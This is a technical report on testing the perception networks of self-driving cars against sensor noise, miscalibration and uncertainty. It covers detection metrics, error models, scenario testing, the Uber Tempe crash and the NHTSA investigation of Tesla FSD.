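# Testing driving perception networks against sensor error and uncertainty

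## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and what is being tested

Perception is the part of a self-driving car's software that turns data from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar into a list or map of what surrounds the car. Neural networks, called perception networks, now do much of this work. Czarnecki and Salay (2019) divide an automated driving system into perception, planning of the car's actions, and control, which carries out the plan through the steering and brakes.

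Sensor data are never exact. Sensor error is any difference between what a sensor reports and what is there, whether from noise, a constant bias, lost data, a slightly misaligned sensor or a late reading. Perception testing measures how much of that error ends up in the network's output and checks whether the car can still drive safely using that output. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) lists what any such test needs: a scenario, a reference (the correct answer, often boxes that people have drawn around each road user), a metric that quantifies the difference between the output and the reference, and a criterion for when the result is good enough.

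### From the pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car might carry six cameras, five radars and one lidar, like each of the two cars that recorded traffic in Boston and Singapore for *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019).

A camera records colour, edges and brightness, which is usually enough to tell a person from a post, but a single image does not directly measure distance. The front camera on these cars spreads 1,600 pixels across a 70-degree field of view. At 40 m, a pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 1.7 m tall covers about 17 by 49 pixels.

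Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. Each echo gives a point in three dimensions, accurate to about 2 cm on this model. The points are sparse because the 32 beams are spread over 40 degrees vertically, which puts neighbouring beams about 0.9 m apart at a distance of 40 m. About two beams hit the pedestrian, and one rotation yields at most ten points on the body.

Radar does the same with radio waves and has a longer range, up to 250 m here. It also measures speed directly, to within 0.1 km/h, from the change in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect). It measures only the speed along the line of sight, so a pedestrian walking straight across the road registers almost no speed. Radar returns are sparser than lidar points and less precise in position.

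The sensors also run at different rates: 12 images, 13 radar readings and 20 lidar rotations a second. The car moves 1.2 m between images, and the software has to allow for that motion before it can combine the sensors' data.

A detector is a perception network that finds objects. Engineers train it on labelled recordings. For each object it finds, it outputs a box (centre, length, width, height and heading), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Engineers then choose a threshold and discard every box whose confidence is below it. A lower threshold keeps more of the real pedestrians, but also more boxes where there is no pedestrian.

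Combining the sensors, which engineers call fusion, poses a problem of geometry, because a pixel stands for a direction and a lidar point for a place. One common solution is to move everything onto a flat grid seen from above, a bird's-eye view. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, do it in these steps:

1. One network condenses each camera image into a coarse array of features, numbers that summarise a patch of the picture. The pedestrian at 40 m is then about one patch wide and three tall.
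2. For each patch, the network estimates how probable each of 118 distances is, from 1 m to 60 m in half-metre steps, and spreads the features along the line of sight in those proportions. Six cameras give about two million points per frame.
3. The software pools the points that fall into each cell of the grid, where a cell might measure 0.4 m by 0.4 m. It flattens the lidar features onto the same grid.
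4. A further network merges the two layers, looking at each cell together with its neighbours, which lets it compensate for small misalignments.
5. The output layers mark likely object centres for each class, and estimate size, rotation and velocity.

For the pedestrian, step 2 is the most sensitive to error. If the network puts most of the probability at 44 m instead of 40 m, the camera's features are placed ten cells beyond the lidar's. Step 3 depends on sensor calibration, the knowledge of each sensor's position, orientation and internal parameters. Liu and colleagues compute the grid cell of every camera point in advance, which is valid only while the calibration stays the same. If a knock turns the camera, the software keeps using the old geometry to place its features.

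The planner receives a processed description of the scene instead of the images. In the open-source driving software Autoware, a tracking stage links detections from frame to frame, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. A prediction stage then adds the path the object will probably take. The information the planner receives about each object includes a probability that it exists, a probability for each class, and a position and orientation with a covariance, a measure of how far they may be off. The planner also receives the state of the traffic lights and an occupancy grid, a map of free and occupied space in which cells beyond the sensors' view count as unknown. Some sensors detect objects themselves and output them directly. For example, *ContinentalArs548Object*, a message format for a Continental radar in the widely used robotics framework ROS, has fields for the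 standard deviation of the position, an existence probability and scores for eight classes.

If the car takes half a second to process what it senses and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 23 m to stop. That leaves 17 m to spare, or 1.2 seconds at the original speed, so the network can miss the pedestrian in about fourteen consecutive images before the car can no longer stop in time. A single missed image is therefore harmless in this case, but the car could not stop in time if a steady error hid the pedestrian for two seconds.

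### Scoring the boxes

To count hits and misses, a tester has to decide when a predicted box matches a true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU): the overlap of the two boxes divided by the space that they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical ones. If the predicted box has the right size and is only shifted sideways, by a distance s that is less than the width w, the formula reduces to

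IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

and the same shift costs a narrow object far more than a wide one.

| Sideways shift | Box 1.8 m wide (car) | Box 0.6 m wide (pedestrian) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 m | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 m | 0.50 | 0 |

KITTI, an older driving benchmark recorded in Karlsruhe, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. If the predicted box is shifted 0.3 m sideways, the car just passes but the pedestrian fails, even with the lower threshold. The pedestrian then counts as both a missed detection and a false alarm, although the network found the person and misplaced them by 30 cm.

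Caesar and colleagues avoid this by matching predicted and real boxes on the distance between their centres on the ground, whatever the size of the object. The rest of the calculation is standard. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the network found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. The average precision for a class is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 per cent. The nuScenes version leaves out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10 per cent, and also averages over matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

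A pedestrian placed 3 m from the true position still counts as found at the loosest of those distances, so mAP alone can hide a large error of position. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds five average errors, which Caesar and colleagues compute only for boxes whose centres lie within 2 m of the true ones:

- position, in metres
- size, as 1 minus the IoU once position and heading are aligned
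- heading, in radians
- velocity, in metres per second
- attributes, such as sitting or standing, as the share that the network gets wrong.

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + the sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))]

An invented detector has an mAP of 50 per cent and errors of 0.30 m, 0.25, 0.40 rad, 0.30 m/s and 0.20. Its five error terms add up to 3.55, so its score is (2.5 + 3.55) / 10, or about 0.61. Because each error is capped at 1, the velocity term falls to zero once the average velocity error reaches 1 m/s, and an error of 5 m/s lowers the score no further. Testers who apply a severe sensor error should therefore read the five errors separately.

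Neither score takes account of where the car is going. A pedestrian in its path weighs as much as one on the far pavement.

### Error, doubt and where the doubt comes from

An error is the difference between a measured value and the true one. The true value isn't available on the road, but the software can supply an uncertainty, which quantifies the doubt about a measured value. Hoss and colleagues sort the doubt about an object into three types. State uncertainty concerns its position, size, heading or speed. For example, the software might report a speed of 0.8 m/s for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s. Existence uncertainty concerns whether the object is there at all, and its errors are the missed object (a false negative) and the ghost object (a false positive). Class uncertainty concerns what kind of object it is, as when the network labels a pedestrian a cyclist. The fields of the Autoware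 message correspond to these three types almost one for one. The types call for different tests because a planner can leave extra room around an uncertain position but can do little about a person who is missing from the object list.

Uncertainty can also be divided by its source. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observations, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the network has not learned. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, give examples from driving. A distant object with only a few lidar returns, or a camera image taken at night, should produce high aleatoric uncertainty.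 An object of a type missing from the training data should produce high epistemic uncertainty. Their example is the motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe.

Kendall and Gal estimate both from one network. They run it several times on the same input, each time with a different random part of its weights switched off, and each run gives a value and a variance for its own noise. The total variance is then roughly

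variance of the values across the runs + average of the stated variances

with the epistemic part first and the aleatoric part second. Suppose the runs place the pedestrian at positions with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and each run states a noise of 0.3 m. The total is √(0.01 + 0.09), about 0.32 m, and nearly all of it is noise. Further training on similar scenes would hardly help this detector, whereas a better sensor might.

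Sensor error can raise both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An image half covered by mud holds less information, which should raise the first, and it may also be unlike anything in the training data, which should raise the second. Confidence calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It is unrelated to the calibration of sensors.

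This report covers only natural errors, which come from weather, wear, vibration, electronics and traffic. Deliberate attacks, such as aiming a laser at the lidar to create false points, need different tests because an attacker looks for the most harmful input.

### Scenarios, and two ways of running them

A scenario describes how a traffic scene develops over time, including the road, the actors, the weather and the light. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) adopts the definition in the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448, under which adding pass and fail criteria to a scenario makes it a test case.

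Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describe test scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is written in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car at night in the rain". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, such as 20 to 50 km/h for the car, 0.5 to 2 m/s for the pedestrian and 0 to 20 mm of rain an hour. It may also specify how likely each value is and how the parameters depend on one another. In the paper's own example, lane width correlates with curve radius. A concrete scenario fixes every value, say 42 km/h, 1.3 m/s and 6 mm an hour, and is the only kind that can be run as a test. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, and even ten values for each of six parameters give a million combinations, so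 someone has to choose which to run.

The meaning of "concrete" is not quite settled. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that are concrete at the level of trajectories from those that are concrete only at the level of attributes. This matters in practice because a starting speed of 42 km/h does not determine where the car will be three seconds later if it can brake.

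The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system is designed for, such as city streets by day and night in no more than moderate rain. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) also treats the ODD as a space of scenarios, with one version in words and another in parameters, and describes a mismatch between the two as a major source of gaps in a specification. For example, testers need a limit in millimetres per hour before they can test up to the edge of "moderate rain".

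Concrete scenarios can be run as open-loop or closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test the data are fixed, typically a recording, and the network's output does not affect later data. Hoss and colleagues concentrate on this form, which lets a tester run many networks on the same raw data. However, an open-loop test cannot show how a network's errors would change the car's behavior. If the driver braked for the pedestrian during the recording, the car in the data slows down even when the network under test reports an empty road. In a closed-loop test the car's actions change what its sensors measure next. If the network detects the pedestrian late, the car brakes late and the pedestrian is closer in the next image. Closed-loop testing usually requires a simulator, and the realism of the simulated sensor data must also be checked.

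Testing follows roughly this order. The tester first sets a pass mark based on how perception errors affect driving, then applies sensor errors to recorded data, generates varied scenarios and searches them for failures. Next, the tester checks that the scenarios are varied and resemble real driving, that simulated sensor data resemble real data, and that the network's confidence drops when it should. Engineers then repair what failed, and the tester runs the tests again before drawing conclusions.

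## How sensor errors become missed or misplaced objects

Before corrupting any data, a tester needs a list of the errors the sensors can make and some idea of how each one affects the network. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the cause-and-effect model from the safety standard ISO 21448 to trace how an error can lead to an accident. A triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a weakness in the network, which then produces a wrong output. That output may or may not make the car do something dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the network encounters an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the car stops despite the wrong output.

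Abrecht and colleagues also note that very different conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. Mud on the lens and a gap in the training data can both cause a network to miss a pedestrian, but the first calls for cleaning the lens and the second for more training data. Testers should therefore record the cause of each miss as well as the miss.

### The list of errors

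| Error | Cause | Simple model | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | Too little light; electronics | Random error in each pixel | Faint objects lose their edges |
| Blur | Motion during the exposure | Average the image along the motion | Small objects smear into the background |
| Glare | Sun or headlights in the lens | Add light, then cap at white | Objects near the light disappear |
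| Dirt | Mud or drops on the lens | Blend in a fixed, blurred mask | The same area stays blind |
| Lidar range noise | Imprecise timing of echoes | Add a random error of about 2 cm | Usually slight |
| Lost beams | Failed laser, dirty window | Delete whole beams or sectors | Too few points on distant objects |
| Lidar crosstalk | Pulses from another lidar | Replace some ranges at random | Stray points in empty space |
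| Fog | Droplets absorb and scatter light | Weaken echoes, add false ones nearby | Distant objects vanish, ghosts appear |
| Radar multipath | Echoes by way of walls or barriers | Add a mirrored copy of a real object | Ghosts that move plausibly |
| Coarse radar angles | Small antenna | Add an error of about a degree | Objects in the wrong lane, or merged |
| Wrong sensor calibration | Knocks, heat, loose mounts | Rotate or shift one sensor's data | Sensors disagree about position |
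| Wrong timing | Delays, unsynchronised clocks | Use older data | Moving objects lag behind |

These deliberately simple models reproduce the result of a physical effect without simulating the process behind it. *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* (Ponn, Müller and Diermeyer, 2019) calls such models phenomenological for this reason. They need far less computing time than tracing every ray of light, and are much more realistic than an ideal sensor model that detects everything in its field of view.

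### Cameras

A camera pixel counts electrons that light has knocked loose. Even under steady light the count varies at random, and if its average is N, its standard deviation is √N. This is shot noise. The electronics add read noise, with a standard deviation of r electrons whatever the brightness. Shot noise and read noise are independent, so their variances add up:

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²)

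With r = 5, a sunlit surface that yields 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and a surface that yields 100 electrons has a ratio of 9. A dark coat at night might yield 10 electrons, for a ratio of 1.7, so a single pixel carries almost no information. Brightening the picture afterwards doesn't help, because it amplifies the signal and the noise by the same factor.

Blur depends on how far the image moves while the shutter is open. The pedestrian from the previous section is 40 m away and about 17 pixels wide. Walking across the road at 1.5 m/s, they move less than one pixel during a 20-millisecond exposure. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the whole image shifts by about 8 pixels during that exposure, or about half the pedestrian's width. Tests that blur only moving objects therefore omit the larger blur caused by the car's turning.

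Ponn and colleagues model glare by counting all the electrons that direct sunlight generates in a pixel as noise. This overstates the noise when the glare is faint and even, because software can partly subtract it. The method is reasonable once the pixel is full, because it then records white regardless of the scene.

Unlike the other camera errors, dirt stays in the same place in the image. When a car and a pedestrian are on course to collide, each at a steady speed, the pedestrian stays at the same angle as seen from the car. A spot of mud can therefore keep hiding the person the car is about to hit until that person's image outgrows the spot.

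### Lidar and radar

Range noise of 2 cm has little effect on a network that sorts points into cells 0.4 m wide. Missing points matter much more, because only about two lidar beams hit a pedestrian at 40 m, and if one of those lasers fails, about half of the pedestrian's points are lost. Crosstalk adds false points. The lidar mistakes another lidar's pulse for its own echo and reports a point in the direction of its beam but at an arbitrary distance.

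Fog weakens the laser pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If a is the loss per metre and r is the distance, the share of the signal that survives both trips is

exp(−2ar)

With a = 0.02 per metre and r = 50 m, this is exp(−2), so 13.5 per cent of the signal returns. At 100 m, less than 2 per cent does. These losses add to the normal weakening with distance. The droplets also reflect some of the light, which produces false points close to the car.

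Ponn and colleagues model missed objects by converting the signal-to-noise ratio into a probability of detection. In sunny conditions, they assume a 50 per cent chance of detection at 10 decibels (dB), where the signal has ten times the power of the noise. This fog cuts the signal to 13.5 per cent of its clear-air power, a loss of 8.7 dB. A target at 15 dB in clear air would fall to about 6 dB, and the lidar would miss it more often than not.

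Radar penetrates fog far better, but people reflect radio waves weakly. Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects them, and Ponn and colleagues set it at 1 m² for a pedestrian and 100 m² for a car. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a pedestrian at 50 m returns only as much power as a car at about 160 m. The model ignores the direction an object is facing, which changes the echo considerably in practice.

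Radar is also poor at measuring angles. At 60 m, an error of 1 degree shifts an object's measured position sideways by about 1 m, enough to make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane, or the reverse. Multipath errors are harder to spot. They occur, for example, when the wave bounces off a guardrail and the longer path creates a mirror image of a real car on the far side of the rail. This ghost moves smoothly, like the real car, so the tracking software is unlikely to reject it. Echoes off the road surface can also cancel the direct echo at certain distances, making a real object fade out briefly.

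### Sensor calibration and timing

If the assumed yaw of a sensor (the direction it faces, left or right) is wrong by 0.5 degrees, a point 60 m away moves sideways by

60 m × sin(0.5°) = 0.52 m

The same error moves a point 5 m away by only 4 cm, so a check against a nearby target in the workshop can easily miss it. By contrast, a 2 cm error in a sensor's position misplaces everything by 2 cm, regardless of distance.

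An error in a camera's assumed pitch (its tilt up or down) can cause a large error in the estimated distance to an object. One clue to a pedestrian's distance is where the feet touch the ground in the image. For a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, the line of sight to feet 40 m away slopes down by 2.1 degrees. If the software has that slope wrong by half a degree, it will calculate a distance of 32 m or 52 m, depending on the direction of the error. A network that also uses other clues will make a smaller mistake.

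Timing errors misplace objects when the car or the object is moving. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a delay of 50 milliseconds puts an object 1 m from where it is now. The software can calculate how far the object has moved since the measurement, but only if the timestamp is correct. In a bend, a timing error looks like a yaw calibration error. A car turning at 20 degrees per second rotates by 1 degree in 50 milliseconds, which shifts an object 60 m away sideways by another metre. The tester can tell the two errors apart by stopping the car, because a timing error then has no effect on stationary objects, while a calibration error remains.

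The list should also include sensors that measure the car's own motion, such as the gyroscope, which is easy to overlook when testing perception. In *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, Matos (2025) ran Autoware in the driving simulator CARLA and either cut off a sensor's output or added severe noise to it. Faults in the lidar and the gyroscope led to erratic driving and collisions. The software tolerated other faults better because of redundancy and sensor fusion. This master's project tested only one software system, so the ranking of faults may not apply to other cars.

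### From bad data to a bad object list

Sensor errors can cause mistakes at several points in the network and the tracker behind it, including at the network's input. A network learns from examples, and nobody can be sure how it will respond to data unlike them. Abrecht and colleagues note that ageing alone can make a sensor's data differ from those examples. When that happens, the network still outputs bounding boxes, sometimes with high confidence, and may report a cluster of fog echoes as an obstacle.

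The confidence threshold can also turn a small sensor error into a missed object. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.55. Slight noise lowers this to 0.48, and the pedestrian disappears from the object list although the network's output has hardly changed. The same drop from 0.95 would have left the pedestrian on the list. Testers should therefore save the detector's boxes before the software applies the threshold, so they can tell whether the network lost the pedestrian entirely or only became slightly less confident.

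Fusion can also cause these errors by attaching camera features to the wrong lidar points. Some networks project each lidar point into the image and give it the features at that position. A yaw error of 0.5 degrees shifts this projection by about 10 pixels. The pedestrian at 40 m is 17 pixels wide, so more than half of the lidar points on the body receive features from the background, and some points on the wall behind may receive features from the person. A network that merges sensor data on a grid seen from above tolerates the same yaw error better, because it moves the pedestrian's camera features by only 0.35 m, less than one cell.

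The last stage is tracking. A tracker usually accepts a new object only after several detections in a row, so that a single ghost does not make the car brake. If it requires three and the detector finds the pedestrian in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the average number of images until the tracker accepts the pedestrian is

(1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p))

| Detections per image | Average wait in images | Wait at 12 images a second |
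|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 3.7 | 0.3 s |
| 70 per cent | 6.4 | 0.5 s |
| 50 per cent | 14 | 1.2 s |

The car in the previous section could safely go about 1.2 seconds without detecting the pedestrian. A detector that finds the pedestrian in every other image would, on average, use up all of that time.

Tracking also turns position errors into speed errors. If the measured position jitters with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the speed calculated from two successive images is off by about 5 m/s. Smoothing reduces this error but makes the tracker slower to respond to real changes. A constant offset of 0.3 m causes no speed error. If a box jumps too far or changes class, the tracker may treat it as a new object and discard the old one's motion history.

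### Why independent Gaussian noise is a poor model

The easiest way to simulate sensor error is to add an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each measurement. This suits read noise and lidar range noise quite well. It makes the test too easy for most of the other errors in the list, because real errors often don't cancel out the way independent ones do.

Take a position error with a standard deviation of σ, averaged over n images. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two images, the standard deviation of the average is

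σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If the error in each image has a standard deviation of σ = 0.3 m, averaging n = 12 images reduces it to 0.09 m when the errors are independent (ρ = 0). When the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.22 m, and more images cannot reduce it below 0.21 m. A calibration error has a ρ of nearly 1, so averaging barely reduces it.

The difference between independent and correlated errors is even clearer for missed objects. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of images and each miss is independent, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. If mud on the lens causes the misses, one miss makes the next very likely, and a two-second gap in detection is an ordinary event. The same is true of points within one lidar scan. If ten points on a pedestrian each have an independent 20 per cent chance of dropping out, all ten vanish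 about once in ten million scans. But if the points lie on two beams, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, all ten vanish in 4 per cent of scans.

Sensors can also fail together. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians independently, both will miss 1 per cent of them. If all the misses happen in fog, that figure could approach 10 per cent, and the second sensor adds much less safety than you would expect from its own miss rate.

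The shape of the distribution is also a problem, because crosstalk and multipath can put a point tens of metres from any real object, which a Gaussian error of 2 cm will never do. A better simulation draws a calibration error once and keeps it for the whole run, lets dirt and lost beams persist for a realistic time, and applies the same fog to every sensor.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and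 Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the software recorded as the car approached at about 72 km/h:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the next lane |
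| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected her when the car was more than 100 m away. She appears on the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before the impact, so the radar and lidar worked as intended at night.

The failure came from how the software processed the detections. Each time it changed the object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving sideways. It treated any object classified as "other" as static, and expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

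When the software finally placed her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the human operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

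The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so a car travelling at 72 km/h would need about 42 m to stop. The car was about 48 m away when the software first changed her class to bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. A correct prediction then would have left just enough distance to stop. Uber's revised software keeps an object's tracking history when its class changes. Uber told NTSB that this version would have identified her and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported. This is Uber's account of its own software on a crash it had already studied, but it is consistent with the timeline.

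The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. One reason was that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

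The Tempe crash involved failures of perception and design much more than of sensors. The unstable classification was a perception failure, while the discarded tracking history, the missing model of a pedestrian crossing mid-block and the suppressed braking were design failures. NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight contributing. The software could easily have passed a test that scored only positions, one frame at a time. To catch the fault, a tester has to run whole sequences, count how often each object changes class, and check its estimated velocity after every change.

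### Tesla's system in reduced visibility

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone, and the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view becomes too poor.

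NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage of the agency's investigation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so the count is not a reliable measure of how often such crashes happen.

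On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and the agency is looking at six more incidents that may be related. On 2 July it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a long list of questions that includes a request for material on an internal document entitled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, described the investigation as still under way.

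Parts of the request would make a good test plan. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and how long it takes to alert the driver. The agency excludes conditions the car can handle, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights.

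The sensors play a larger part here than in Tempe. Glare and dust remove information before the network receives the image, even when the camera works perfectly. Losing the vehicle ahead is a perception failure. NHTSA has not yet concluded that there is a defect, but if its concerns prove correct, the late or missing warning is a design failure. The decision to do without radar may be part of that failure, since a second kind of sensor could have shown that the cameras were missing something. A tester can check for this by increasing the glare step by step and recording the level at which the network loses the vehicle ahead and the level at which the system warns the driver. The warning has to come at a lower level of glare than the loss, and early enough for the driver to take over.

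## Setting the pass mark by the effect on driving

Suppose a tester adds fog to a recording and a detector's mAP falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The drop shows that the network detects objects less well in fog, but not which objects it now misses or whether missing them would affect the car's driving. To set a useful pass mark, the tester has to start from what the car must do, such as stop for a pedestrian, and work back to what the network must detect.

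### Why mAP is a poor guide to safety

In a test set with 1,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in the car's path, one detector might miss 20 people on distant pavements and another might miss the 20 in the path. Both would have a recall of 98 per cent and, if their confidences were otherwise alike, the same average precision. The same problem affects false alarms. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) points out that a detector that always reports a nonexistent car directly ahead gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports it 30 m behind.

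mAP can also stay constant while the car becomes less safe. Average precision depends on how the detector ranks its boxes and not on the confidence values themselves. If fog halves every confidence, the ranking and the mAP stay the same, but with a threshold of 0.5 almost every object disappears from the list. Testers should therefore also report recall at the threshold the car actually uses.

The score also doesn't account for how long an error lasts. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argue that losing one object for a long interval may matter more than the average error over the same period.

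### From stopping distance to a detection requirement

If a car travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes at a rate a, its stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

For the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the two terms are 6.9 m and 16.1 m. The software therefore has to detect a pedestrian in the car's path at least 23 m away.

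Now suppose fog cuts the detection range to 18 m. Setting d to 18 m and solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

v = −a × t + √((a × t)² + 2 × a × d) = −3 + √(9 + 216) = 12 m/s

The highest speed from which the car can stop in time in this fog is 43 km/h. A car approaching at 50 km/h would still be moving at about 28 km/h when it hit the pedestrian. The engineers can either improve the network until it detects pedestrians at 23 m in this fog, or make the car recognise the fog and slow down to 43 km/h. The tester needs to know which they chose, because the second option requires testing the fog warning as well as the detector.

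The required range depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Speed | Dry road, 0.5 s delay | Dry road, 0.8 s delay | Wet road (4 m/s²), 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 12 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 27 m | 31 m |
| 70 km/h | 41 m | 47 m | 57 m |

The delay has to include the tracker's wait for several detections in a row. If the original half-second left this wait out, the safe speed for an 18 m range falls from 43 km/h to 38 km/h when the detector finds the pedestrian in 90 per cent of images (an average wait of 0.3 s), and to 28 km/h when it finds them in 50 per cent (1.2 s). These speeds are still too high for a pass mark, because they use the average wait and the tracker will take longer to confirm many pedestrians. It would be better to base the pass mark on a delay that the tracker rarely exceeds.

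The required range also needs a margin for position errors. If the network places a pedestrian 4 m too far away and does not correct the error as the car approaches, the planner may brake 4 m too late. The required range at 50 km/h on a dry road then rises from 23 m to 27 m.

The finished requirement might read: "At 50 km/h on a dry road, the software must confirm every pedestrian in the car's path at a distance of at least 27 m, in all but a stated share of encounters." That share depends on how much risk is acceptable, and proving that the software stays within it requires failure-rate statistics. To check the requirement on a recording, the tester notes the distance at which the tracker confirms each pedestrian and the longest gap in detection after that.

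Other manoeuvres need their own calculations. If a car takes 5 seconds to turn across oncoming traffic, it has to detect a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h from about 70 m away. A longer detection range doesn't help when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, so the tester should record such cases separately instead of counting them as network failures.

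### Building a perception error model

The stopping-distance formula assumes that the car detects the pedestrian once and then brakes steadily. In practice detections come and go, positions jitter, and the planner may react badly to either. A perception error model lets the tester study these effects without simulating any images or laser pulses. It takes the simulator's list of true objects and adds the kinds of mistakes the network makes. Building and using one takes five steps:

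1. Run the network on drives for which the true boxes are known, and match its boxes to the true ones. For each true object, record whether the network found it and how far off its position, size, heading and speed were. Record unmatched boxes as false alarms.
2. Record the circumstances of each error, such as distance, class, weather and occlusion (how much of the object is hidden).
3. Fit a model that predicts the errors from the circumstances. For example, the chance of detecting a pedestrian might be 98 per cent at 10 m and 70 per cent at 40 m, and lower if a parked car hides the legs. The model also needs to reproduce how long errors last.
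4. Place the model between the simulator and the planner. In every time step, it deletes some true objects, moves others and, if it is good enough, adds ghosts. The planner drives using the altered list.
5. Run each scenario many times, because the errors are random, and count collisions and near misses. Repeat the runs with the unaltered list to find out how many of the collisions happen even with perfect perception.

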